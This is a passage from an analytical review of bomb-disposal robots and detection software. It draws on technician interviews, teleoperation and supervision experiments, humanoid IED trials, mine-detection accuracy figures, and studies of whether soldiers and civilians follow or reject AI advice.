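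Carpenter asked Brady whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions. "Yes and no," he said. If nobody knew what would happen when something was pulled, he would send the robot, because losing it was much better than losing a person and the unit had spares. But each robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and if a bomb destroyed one he had used for four months, he would have to learn another. His "yes" was therefore more about familiarity than affection. Some caution is sensible for that reason, since an operator may well be clumsier with an unfamiliar robot on the next call-out.

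Carpenter concludes that, by the participants' own accounts, danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Some press coverage went further. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presents its headline claim as her conclusion, but in her dissertation she raises it only as a possibility for others to investigate.

Carpenter's finding is weaker than it looks. The question about decisions was not one of her twelve standard questions, and she may not have asked it of all 23 people. They were also judging themselves, in a profession that values keeping feelings apart from the job, and several described shutting their emotions away until the work was over. A technician whose fondness for a robot had delayed a decision by a minute might not have noticed, or might not have wanted to say so. Carpenter could not go on call-outs to compare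 what technicians said with what they did. Unit records might help if they showed whether teams held back a robot they had used for months when a newer spare was available.

### What the robots could not do

Aaron, an Army staff sergeant, most often felt anger and frustration with robots. His would lose its radio link, or start spinning in circles on the way to a device for no reason he could find. Sarah, also in the Army, said losing the link for two or three seconds was enough to disorient her. She had learned to take a breath, turn the cameras, and work out where the robot was before going on. Mino, in the Air Force, never had much confidence in his robot. Its batteries died, and it swerved into walls.

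Jeremy described a problem that a designer might easily miss. Teams used shock tube, a thin plastic line that fires an explosive charge from a distance, and it sometimes got tangled in the robot placing the charge. Someone then had to walk out and free it, which the robot was supposed to make unnecessary. Technicians also made their own repairs and improvements, such as taping a tool to the claw.

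Engineers can learn from stories like these what to fix, but they can't work out a failure rate. Aaron's robot spun "occasionally", which could mean one run in ten or one in five hundred, and people remember failures more readily than uneventful runs. Accounts of the robots' successes are imprecise too. Bogosh, the repair manager quoted by AFCEA, said that well over 100 people were alive because of the robots, but admitted that an exact number was hard to calculate.

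Participants agreed with the official preference for sending a robot whenever possible. "They're expendable," said Rashad, an Army staff sergeant. Bogosh used the same word, and said that a team might deliberately let a robot blow up along with the IED. Technicians went themselves when the robot was stuck, was out of contact or could not do the job. Even then, they had often sent the robot first. Marshall said that even a robot that could not disarm the bomb could show him what was on the ground before he put on the suit, and that this made him much less likely to be killed.

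Simon said that on that walk he wondered whether the device would turn out to be the opposite of what the team had expected, and whether he could change the plan with the tools he was carrying. He warned that operators who do not know their robot's limits are in trouble. Others worried that relying too much on robots would leave technicians with too little practice at solving problems without them, which was Bainbridge's concern about industrial operators.

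Omar liked some automatic functions, but none that started without his command. When engineers asked him about such features, he told them he did not want a robot that had flipped over to set itself upright unless he told it to. He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that a robot that has toppled beside a bomb may be lying against a wire. An engineer could reasonably regard self-righting as an improvement, and talking to a technician reveals a problem that counting how often the function worked would not.

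### Later interviews

Carpenter's participants described the TALONs, PackBots and older machines used in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. Some of their complaints may no longer apply, and Jeremy thought that robots had improved a lot since 2003. But radio links were still a problem ten years later. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023) draws on interviews with 13 operators of remote machinery in Britain and the United States, three of whom worked in ordnance disposal. The researchers, at the University of Bristol and the space company Thales Alenia Space, wanted lessons for operating robots in orbit.

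The ordnance operators noticed no delay over optical fibre, but up to one or two seconds by radio. One of them said this delay makes it hard to open a car door, which is a common job. The robot's grip can slip as the door swings, and the operator has less than a second to correct it, so with a delay the door has slipped away before the operator sees it happen. The team taped and zip-tied a crowbar to the robot and used it to hook the door open. Another operator said that much of the work comes down to "procedures rather than technology", which is close to what the Cranfield thesis concluded about Northern Ireland.

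To rank what makes operators trust a system, the researchers gave each item 3 points if an operator treated it as a must, 2 for a should, 1 for a could, and minus 3 if the operator did not want it. They then averaged the points. A thorough engineering understanding of the machine's abilities, limits and quirks ranked first for every group except the surgeons, who were content to leave that understanding to the supplier's engineers. Hours of practice and several camera views also ranked high. Only a surgeon and a nuclear operator mentioned artificial intelligence that picks out features in the camera picture. There were only three ordnance operators, so one person moving from "must" to "could" shifts their group's average by two-thirds of a point, and small differences in the bomb-disposal rankings mean little. The low interest in recognition software may reflect how little these operators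 had used it.

Other interviews suggest that technicians can be slow to accept new machines. *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021), a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, began with informal conversations with a small group of veterans and serving personnel, whom Anderson and Mun call EOD technicians in slides from 2019. They wanted simple equipment with only the features a mission needs, relied on their team's opinion of a device as much as on their own experience, and rejected new technology in favour of older systems they trusted. Several had been seriously injured when technology failed, which Anderson and Mun note as a possible bias, but such an experience is also a good reason to trust technology less. Rejecting the new machines may therefore have been good sense rather than disuse, though the interviews don't show whether those machines were better than the older ones.

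Anderson and Mun propose to speed up acceptance with a trust score of up to 300 points, 100 each for a robot's hardware, algorithms and communication links. The three separate scores would be more useful to a technician than the total, because a sturdy robot with a poor radio link could score the same overall as one that is fairly good at everything. Lee and See advised trusting each function separately.

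People in related jobs have similar priorities. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes an exercise with KHG, a German nuclear emergency service, whose staff put reliability first, preferred simple machines that are easy to learn, and were wary of AI and autonomous functions that nobody had systematically evaluated. The team sent in a second robot to give the operator another view of the first, as Jed's teams had also done. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness in Robot-Assisted Emergency Response* (Ruan, Stolkin and colleagues, 2025) still lists unreliable communications among the limits on robots in the field. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), researchers showed eight police professionals in Virginia slides about fleets of cheap patrol robots, then talked to them. Those conversations are better evidence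 of what police might want than of how they behave with a robot they know.

Manufacturers can also watch technicians at work. At the National Robot Rodeo in Colorado in August 2025, military and police bomb teams tried equipment from 29 companies in nine scenarios, according to the US Navy ordnance centre NSWC Indian Head Division (2025). At an event like this, manufacturers can see a gripper slip off a car door, which an operator might forget to mention in an interview. But the event lasts five days, whereas Brady had spent four months learning the quirks of the robot he described.

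## Tests of remote operation and automated recognition of explosives

Researchers can learn from interviews that a technician loses her bearings when the video cuts out, as Sarah did, but not how much time operators generally lose this way or which controls would help them. To find out, they give several people the same robot and task, then time them and count their mistakes. They nearly always run these tests in laboratories and simulators, where an operator who drops something can pick it up and try again.

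### Why remote work is hard

An operator at a control point usually sees the device on flat video. *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (2026) explains that a single camera has a narrow view and lacks stereoscopic cues, the small differences between what the left and right eyes see. On a flat screen, a small bag near the camera and a larger one farther away can look the same size. The operator may therefore close the gripper short of the handle, or push the bag backwards while reaching for it.

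A narrow view also makes it hard to tell where things are in relation to the robot. According to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), the operator has to judge clearance, keep track of the route and relate each camera's picture to the robot's body. If the arm camera points left while the tracks point forwards, the operator may not see a wire in the robot's path, and a wire in the middle of the picture is actually off to the left.

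Delay makes this worse. The ordnance operators whom the Bristol researchers interviewed reported radio delays of up to one or two seconds. If a robot drives at half a metre per second and its video arrives one second late, it has already reached a tripwire that the operator sees half a metre ahead. The safe response is to move a little, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up, which takes time.

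Many controls also give little or no sense of force. Someone unscrewing a jar by hand can feel the thread bind, but an operator with a joystick sees only that the gripper has stopped turning. L3Harris (2025) showed British operators a two-armed attachment on a T7 and suggested that it could unzip backpacks and unscrew the end caps of pipe bombs. The T7's own hand grip lets operators "feel their way" through disarming a bomb, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2018). Citing a study with the US Army Research Lab, L3Harris claims that its force-feedback controls reduce both workload and task time by 20%. Its announcement doesn't give the number of participants or describe the controls used for comparison, so the 20% is hard to interpret.

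*Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024) describes a study in which more than 70 non-experts in Britain and Japan operated three different robots with two control methods. The participants reported high frustration and physical stress with every robot. Previous experience of virtual reality made no significant difference to how well they did.

### A depth aid from a garage

Daniel Trombone, a US Air Force bomb technician, needed a project for the last year of his engineering degree and asked his unit what he could fix in two months. As Broughton, in *From Capstone to Combat Readiness*, recounts, a familiar complaint was that nobody could judge depth on the robot's screen. Technicians had been watching shadows or attaching zip ties to the gripper. (A gripper and its shadow meet when the gripper touches a surface, and a tie of known length presumably bends when the object is that close.)

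Trombone built a device that puts a fixed visual reference into the camera's view. He paid for hobby-grade parts himself and mounted the first version on a robot with C-clamps and tape. Another airman, Matt Ruben, designed the housing and brackets. Dunn reports in *New system seeks to upgrade explosive ordnance disposal robots, aid technicians* that the system uses infrared sensors and LED lights. Trombone told Dunn that stereoscopic cameras would cost more, be easier to jam and be harder to repair in the field.

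By 2025 the pair had a manufacturing partner, and the Air Force had applied for a patent. Broughton reports that the prototype helped operators judge distance and work more precisely, but neither account includes measurements. The effect would be easy to measure by having a dozen technicians each grasp the same handle twenty times with the aid and twenty times without it, and counting the failed grasps. The Air Force should run this test before it buys the aid in quantity, because extra depth information slowed skilled operators down in one experiment.

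### Four ways to control the same robot

*Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) is the most relevant of the operator studies because some of the participants were bomb technicians. The twelve participants were all experienced robot operators. Six had a background in explosive ordnance disposal, and three of those were professional technicians. The other six had operated robots for MIT in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition.

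The operators controlled a two-armed robot that they could not see directly. In the easiest task, they put a cylinder into a container. In another, they steadied a box with one hand while pulling a cylinder out of it with the other. In the third, they pulled a cabinet open by a rope handle, reached inside and pressed a button. Each operator did each task twice with each of four control methods, for a total of 288 runs.

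| Control method | What the operator does | Time taken | Unintended collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with camera views | Moves a small model of the robot's arms, which the robot copies at once | Shortest on average | More than with suggested motions |
| Copying, with an added 3D view | The same, with a 3D picture of the scene as well | Longer than with cameras alone | More than with suggested motions |
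| Posing on screen | Drags virtual hands into position, previews the motion that the software works out, and approves it | Longest | More than with suggested motions |
| Suggested motions | Asks the software for the next motion, previews it, then approves it or takes over | Not significantly different from copying | Fewest |

Operators described the added 3D view as very informative, but it slowed them down without making them significantly more accurate. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues attribute this to the effort of adjusting the view while operating the model arms. The view also appeared on an ordinary flat monitor, so operators had to rotate it to judge depth. A headset may work better. *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) cites research in which a fixed pair of cameras gave VR users a sense of depth without the disorientation that 360-degree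 video often causes. Trombone's reference mark might avoid the problem more simply, since the operator has nothing to adjust.

When posing on screen, the EOD group took significantly longer than the competition group, who had used that kind of screen before. With suggested motions on the same screen, the difference in time disappeared. This matters for the argument that a robot is a tool, because if results depended on the person, a better machine should not have closed the gap between operators.

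This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because everyone in the study was skilled and the gap that closed came from familiarity with one interface. The competition group was still more careful. Across the four methods combined, they knocked the target out of place less often and needed fewer second attempts at a grasp.

The suggestions also depended on a person having demonstrated each task to the robot beforehand. The software then adapted the demonstration to the objects' current positions, but nobody can demonstrate how to open a bag whose contents are unknown. The researchers did not test whether operators would approve deliberately bad suggestions, a kind of deference that other experiments measure. Participants trained for as long as they liked and took frequent breaks over two days, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired technician would perform on the third call-out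 of a night.

### Knowing when to step in

The operator of a robot that drives itself needs a different skill, knowing when to interrupt it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 staff and doctoral students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced.

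Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. The researchers had built a failure into each one, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could interrupt the robot once in each system by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they placed the waypoint, when the simulation stopped. The researchers later ran it forward to see how much more tunnel the robot would have covered.

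Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came near a wall. Intermediate and experienced participants gave it more time to recover by itself, and the robot covered more ground with their help than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference to the ground covered, and some novices made the robot perform worse.

So the operator's skill mattered, as supporters of the tool argument would expect. But in one of the four scenarios, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that mistake.

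The differences between groups are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Jiang and colleagues analysed the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, although each person made four. Intervening also ended the scenario, so bored participants may have intervened early. Real supervisors, unlike the participants, can intervene again if the first attempt fails.

Novices rated their confidence in their own interventions at an average of 7.0 out of ten, experienced participants at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered, but if the pattern is real, asking people how confident they are is a poor way to choose an operator.

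Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. This works when the robot can detect that it is stuck. The robot that turned into the wrong tunnel did not signal a problem, and an operator who had learned to wait for a request would have made an error of omission by letting it continue.

Patience may also be less useful beside a bomb than in an empty tunnel, where waiting ten seconds to see whether a robot frees itself wastes at most ten seconds. A robot that wriggles free next to a device may drag a track across a wire. Omar, who did not want his robot to right itself without permission, would probably have stopped it at once.

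### How much practice is enough

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, robot operators had to learn to open doors and climb stairs on the job, while wearing protective clothing. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, cite this as a reason to study how long training should last. Their 20 participants operated a simulated robot with *variable autonomy*, meaning it could either follow the joystick or drive itself to a point on the map. All of them could switch between the two modes, and for half of them the software could also switch if the robot was doing worse than expected.

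Everyone first trained for 20 to 25 minutes, until they could finish a practice course within a time limit and without a collision. They then drove the robot through a maze to a trapped victim and back, five times. During each run, the robot's laser sensor became unreliable for 30 seconds. At another point, the operator worked on puzzles about rotated shapes for 30 seconds, to simulate interruptions such as briefing a commander.

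The average time fell from roughly 291 seconds on the first run to 281 on the fifth, with little difference between the two groups. One of the experimenters, who knew the system well, needed only 272 or 273 seconds. Chiou and colleagues therefore conclude that participants had not reached their best after about an hour and a quarter. How much training is enough remains unknown, and the experimenter's times are a weak benchmark because they come from one person's single run in each mode.

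A gain of under 4% is also small. But the task was mostly driving, and participants let the robot drive itself about three-quarters of the time. Operating an arm with six joints is harder and would probably take longer to learn. Chiou and colleagues sensibly recommend, where practical, watching trainees' performance until it levels off instead of setting the training time in advance.

The expert steered by hand for about 40% of the time, nearly twice as much as the participants did on their last run. The few collisions in the study all happened under manual control. An expert may know when taking over is worth the risk, but one person's behaviour isn't enough to show that. The researchers also point out that nothing in the experiment surprised the participants, who knew that the puzzles and the sensor trouble were coming. In the field, a technician may not expect a second device.

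### Standard tests for response robots

These studies are difficult to compare because each used its own robot, tasks and scores. Standard tests avoid this problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designs test courses for emergency-response robots, and ASTM International, a standards body, publishes test methods based on them. The courses include ramps, blocks of uneven height, and objects to inspect or pick up, all of which any laboratory or bomb squad can copy. An operator repeats one task many times while a tester records the time and the failures. Chiou and colleagues modelled their simulated maze on a NIST arena.

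The same test course can measure either the robot or the operator. If one operator drives two robots over it, the difference in scores is mostly due to the robots. If ten operators drive the same robot, their scores can be used to rank them. A squad can also repeat the test every few months to see whether anyone's skill is fading.

Testing a robot's reliability takes more repetition than people tend to expect. A demonstration in which a robot opens one door once is weak evidence that it can open doors in general. Even ten successes in a row prove little, because a robot that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of achieving them. Its chance of thirty successes in a row is only about 4%.

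A standard course measures driving and handling. The operator knows what every object is and that none of them will explode, and nobody has rearranged the course to defeat the robot. A high score is therefore good evidence that a technician can place a tool accurately, but no evidence that they would choose the right one.

### Trials of whole bomb-disposal tasks

*Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test closer to a complete call-out, using a humanoid robot. The NASA-led team chose the tasks with bomb technicians. Valkyrie had to cross broken ground, squeeze through a gap about half a metre wide, open a car door, take out a bag and shut it in a blast-proof container. The operator sat behind a curtain and gave high-level commands, such as where to walk, while the software worked out the footsteps.

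The best run took 26 minutes 49 seconds. The robot stood still for 13 minutes 14 seconds of that time (49%), which Jorgensen and colleagues count as operator pauses. The label is a little unfair to the operator because the pauses included waiting for the software to plan a path, which could take 10 to 40 seconds on broken ground, as well as turning the camera view and checking the plan. Faster software would remove some of this time, but some is worth keeping because being able to stop and think is one advantage of using a robot.

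Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded. The robot fell in ten of the others, and in the remaining four it got into a position from which it could not continue walking. Faulty readings from the force sensors in its feet caused six of the falls. The 58% success rate is now out of date, because the team had dealt with the causes of these failures by the time it published and humanoid robots have improved since. But the team reported the number of attempts and a reason for each failure, and much less has been published about more recent trials of bomb-disposal robots.

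One example is the British trial mentioned earlier, in which robots opened doors and fired disruptors. Scientists from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran it over four days, and the Ministry of Defence announced the results in February 2025. The disruptors fired either high-energy projectiles or jets of fluid. According to *Dogs of war*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, one of the robots was Boston Dynamics' Spot. It carried a disruptor to the device. Dstl also tried drones with software to detect threats and watch for people inside the safety cordon.

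Soldier reports that Spot moved "swiftly and accurately" to the ideal position. The official announcement, which ASDNews reprinted, adds that bomb-disposal operators praised the technology. Neither source gives the number of attempts, the failures or the time per task. They also do not state whether a technician or the software chose the "ideal position".

Dstl may well have the figures, and there are reasons to keep bomb-makers from learning how often a disruptor misses. The work has also continued. A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that there had been three more trials of land robots for bomb disposal since the announcement, but gave no results, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bomb Disposal* (2025).

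### Software that helps to read an X-ray

Technicians rely so heavily on X-ray pictures that software that helps interpret them would directly affect the diagnosis. *US Army EOD techs evaluate X-ray prototype during Project Convergence Capstone* (Ham, 2025) describes how two US Army technicians, Staff Sergeant Cory Brunt and Sergeant Joshua Marsh, assessed a prototype Vidisco scanner at an Army experiment in the Californian desert in 2025. The scanner uses AI and augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world.

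Brunt had only a few days to learn the system. It works on the same principles as the scanner that technicians had mainly used for the previous five years, but the screens and setup are completely different. He said the tests aimed to reduce the time spent at the device and the amount of equipment taken there. He also warned that "overengineering solutions can be a detriment to mission success", because sometimes a technician needs only a rope and a knife.

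Ham reports no detection figures. Two people's impressions after a few days can reveal a confusing menu or a heavy battery, but not whether the software overlooks detonators. Testing that would require X-raying a few hundred packages, some containing a device and others only a phone charger and cables, and having technicians read the images with and without the software.

The US armed forces have since held a larger event on X-ray equipment. In July 2026, technicians from all four services used several vendors' equipment in four scenarios at a training centre in Virginia, according to NSWC IHD (2026), the Navy's ordnance centre. The scenarios emphasised time spent at the device and hard-to-reach objects. Vendors again demonstrated their equipment and users commented on it. The published account includes no scores.

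### Finding mines and shells automatically

Researchers publish far more figures on software that looks for mines and unexploded shells. *AI for Explosive Ordnance Detection in Clearance Operations*, by Kischelewski, Cathcart and colleagues, reviews 100 studies that used real data. In 93 of them, the aim was to find individual objects. Most of those 93 used ground-penetrating radar or metal detectors, which can find buried items, and 16 used images from ordinary, thermal or other cameras. The best image-based programs found up to 90% of the objects.

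A *miss* is a real munition that the program fails to mark, and a *false alarm* is a mark on something harmless. Researchers usually report *recall*, the share of real items that the program finds, so the miss rate is one minus the recall. They also report *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a program finds more real items with fewer false alarms. The score is useful for ranking programs, but a clearance team can't use it to calculate how many mines are left in a field.

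Recognition programs tend to score well when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Agrawal-Chung (2024), in *Comparing Surface Landmine Object Detection Models on a New Drone Flyby Dataset*, trained four programs to find two types of Russian mine in drone pictures taken from a height of ten metres. The programs scored between about 0.82 and 0.89 on images from the same collection. Those were good results for objects the size of a drinks can, but the study did not test the programs in a new place or on a third type of mine.

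*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 versions of detection software on pictures of replicas of two small anti-personnel mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2. The training pictures came from grass and gravel in Italy. On new pictures from the same setting, the best program scored 0.908. On pictures from the United States, with different slopes, camera angles and partly hidden mines, a different program did best. It scored 0.799, with a recall of 0.675, meaning it missed about a third of the mines.

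That miss rate applies to single pictures. A drone films the same mine several times as it passes, which gives the program several chances to detect it. If the program's mistakes in three pictures were unrelated, it would miss the mine in all three about 3% of the time (0.325 × 0.325 × 0.325). But the mistakes are probably related, because a leaf that half covers a mine in one frame will still cover it in the next. The true miss rate for a whole flight is therefore probably between 3% and 33%.

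Lekhak and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by Baur, with a much larger drop. Its program found PFM-1 mines with 99.3% accuracy when the test data were only partly separate from the training data, but with 71.5% accuracy when they were completely separate. Performance also fell when soil or plants covered part of the mine. Anyone who saw only the 99.3% figure would trust the program far too much in a new field.

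Labeling errors can make the scores wrong. Lekhak and colleagues found missing and false labels in the original version of their picture collection, and the names of the two mines were swapped in the American part. Correcting the swap alone raised the average score of one family of programs by about 25 percentage points in the unfamiliar setting. Such errors could just as easily make a program look better than it is.

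None of these scores gives a false-alarm rate for a real field, where harmless objects vastly outnumber mines. Suppose a team divides a drone survey into 10,000 small squares, 20 of which contain a mine. With a recall of 0.675, the program finds 13 or 14 of the mines and misses the other six or seven. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty squares (an invented figure), the team gets about 100 false alarms, and only about one alarm in eight is real. The team could find more mines by making the program more sensitive, but it would have more false alarms to check.

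The marks can still help the team decide where to look first, but it would be dangerous to treat the unmarked squares as clear. Kischelewski and colleagues similarly regard AI as a tool for experts and call for tests under realistic conditions with standard data. They also quote critics who consider some recent efforts "potentially hazardous" and "insufficiently tested".

Results for buried objects are somewhat better. Kischelewski and colleagues report that neural networks trained on metal-detector data generally carried over well from one test site to another, possibly because a metal detector responds more to the object than to the appearance of the ground. Metal detectors do not help with devices that contain almost no metal.

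### Devices the program has not seen

The American pictures showed a new place and mines that varied in size and colour, but the two types of mine were nominally the ones the software had been trained on. Bomb technicians often deal with objects that are harder to recognise. A factory-made shell that has partially detonated or spent decades in wet soil may have lost its paint, tail and identifying markings. A program trained on clean examples may miss it or, perhaps worse, misidentify it with high confidence as something similar.

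Improvised explosive devices (IEDs) have no standard appearance. The maker may use a cooking pot, a water bottle or a length of drainpipe, and a program that can recognise every type of mine has no basis for marking any of these. Makers also adapt their devices to whatever detects them. Finding IEDs therefore has too little in common with finding known mines for a 90% recall on mines to serve as an estimate of recall on IEDs, or even as a cautious upper limit to be scaled down.

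Larger picture collections help with part of this. *AMLID* (2025) provides 12,078 labelled pictures of 21 types of mine, taken with both ordinary and thermal cameras because time of day, soil and season affect which is more useful. Software could also flag its low-confidence answers. Lekhak and others have tried this with pictures of surface ordnance, but only on simulated data. If it worked in the field, it would help technicians judge which answers to trust.

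In April 2026, Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* described a British Army trial lasting several weeks, in which a bomb-disposal regiment in Essex searched varied ground for dozens of replica mines and shells. Drones sent back sensor data, and soldiers used AI tools to find and identify the items. Dstl reports that it could quickly retrain the software to recognise new types of threat, but gives no rates for misses or false alarms. Rapid retraining would be an advantage against an enemy who keeps changing designs. But it requires pictures of the new device, so whoever meets the first one will have to recognise it without the software's help.

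## Experiments on taking or refusing a machine's advice

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues let skilled operators approve or refuse a robot's suggested motions, but never included deliberately bad suggestions, which are needed to test whether people catch a machine's mistakes. Experimenters usually ask people a question, show them the machine's answer, which is sometimes wrong on purpose, and see whether they change their own. Military versions mostly use pictures of aircraft or possible human targets, and the results conflict. In some experiments, people defer to the machine most of the time. In others, they trust it less than they would trust a person, or ignore it.

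### One round of the aircraft test

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out at once whether each answer was right.

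Participants then completed ten timed rounds. Suppose a participant has ten seconds to look at an aircraft with part of its tail hidden, and answers "enemy". On the next screen, she sees a reminder of her answer and reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as friendly and "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions. She can then stick with "enemy" or switch to "friendly".

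The computer chose each part of that message at random. The adviser could be an algorithm or a human analyst, thoroughly tested or "still undergoing testing", and right or wrong. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Right and wrong advice were equally likely, even from the thoroughly tested adviser, but participants had no way of knowing this.

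Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often in harder rounds and when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. A well-tested human persuaded them more often than a well-tested algorithm, but the reverse was true of half-trained advisers. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched answers after an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This is sensible, because people who know they are bad at a task should listen more to advice.

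Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice rose from 20% for people at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this reading, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and those who know it well trust it about the right amount.

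The curve alone can't establish that, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches only 16% of the time may be discerning or merely stubborn. The appendix has better evidence because it compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of corrections rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, few participants were real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 answered both questions about AI correctly.

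Another problem is that the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. Many of these people could barely do the task. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so switching to its answer is hard to call a bias.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations and earned a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for taking part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

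The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
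| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds analysed, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could make an error of commission by following it. The estimates from the statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted to the rounds with wrong advice are more useful. In those rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (range of uncertainty 4.4% to 12.1%), and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The two ranges do not overlap.

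The figures for algorithm aversion are much less trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all. About four-ninths of these, or 524, would have come with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the analysis includes 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 1,592.

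So the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who answered "enemy", read that the AI also said "enemy" and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The appendix has no coding rule to settle this, but it includes a sample screen from such a round, in which a human analyst calls an aircraft friendly after the participant has said the same.

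A rough reconstruction shows how much this could matter. If the cadets' 20 errors were 8.3% of their rounds with wrong advice, there were about 241 such rounds, which leaves 275 with correct advice. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those and switched in 46. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 63 of the 275 needed correcting. The cadets would then have accepted the correction in 46 cases and refused it in 17, or about a quarter. If the time limit had cut their accuracy to 65%, they would have refused about half of the corrections they needed. The published 44% therefore doesn't show how often cadets refuse a correction they need, and it doesn't support the conclusion that aversion is the more common fault.

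The errors of commission do not have this problem, because a participant could make one only by changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The cadets therefore did follow bad advice less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI is responsible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

Skill at the task is an obvious rival explanation, since the cadets could mostly tell the aircraft apart and the civilians mostly could not. Kahn and colleagues included practice scores in their model and found they had no significant effect, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, because someone who guesses every time has almost a one-in-five chance of getting at least four right. Adjusting for it would account for only part of any difference in skill.

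The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets took it three years later. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap is harmless because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. Yet both studies rest on the theory that knowing about AI changes how people treat its advice, and Kahn and colleagues accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge reflects three more years of AI tools. Testing students at an ordinary American university in the same month as the cadets would have been a cleaner comparison.

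Better evidence of the cadets' good judgement is that they paid attention to what they read about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, without explanation, but the cadets switch less there too.) Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group. The cadets' behaviour resembles calibrated trust, but they were responding to a description, and the advice was equally unreliable in both conditions. With real equipment, the description may come from the company selling it.

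Neither study tested errors of omission, because participants who got no advice had no chance to act on its absence. An older experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), tested them in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse at monitoring than participants without it. They missed events that the computer did not report, and also followed its recommendations when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

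### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studied a task closer to an officer's approval of an air strike than the survey in which cadets sorted aircraft. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of an AI system that recommends targets, and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

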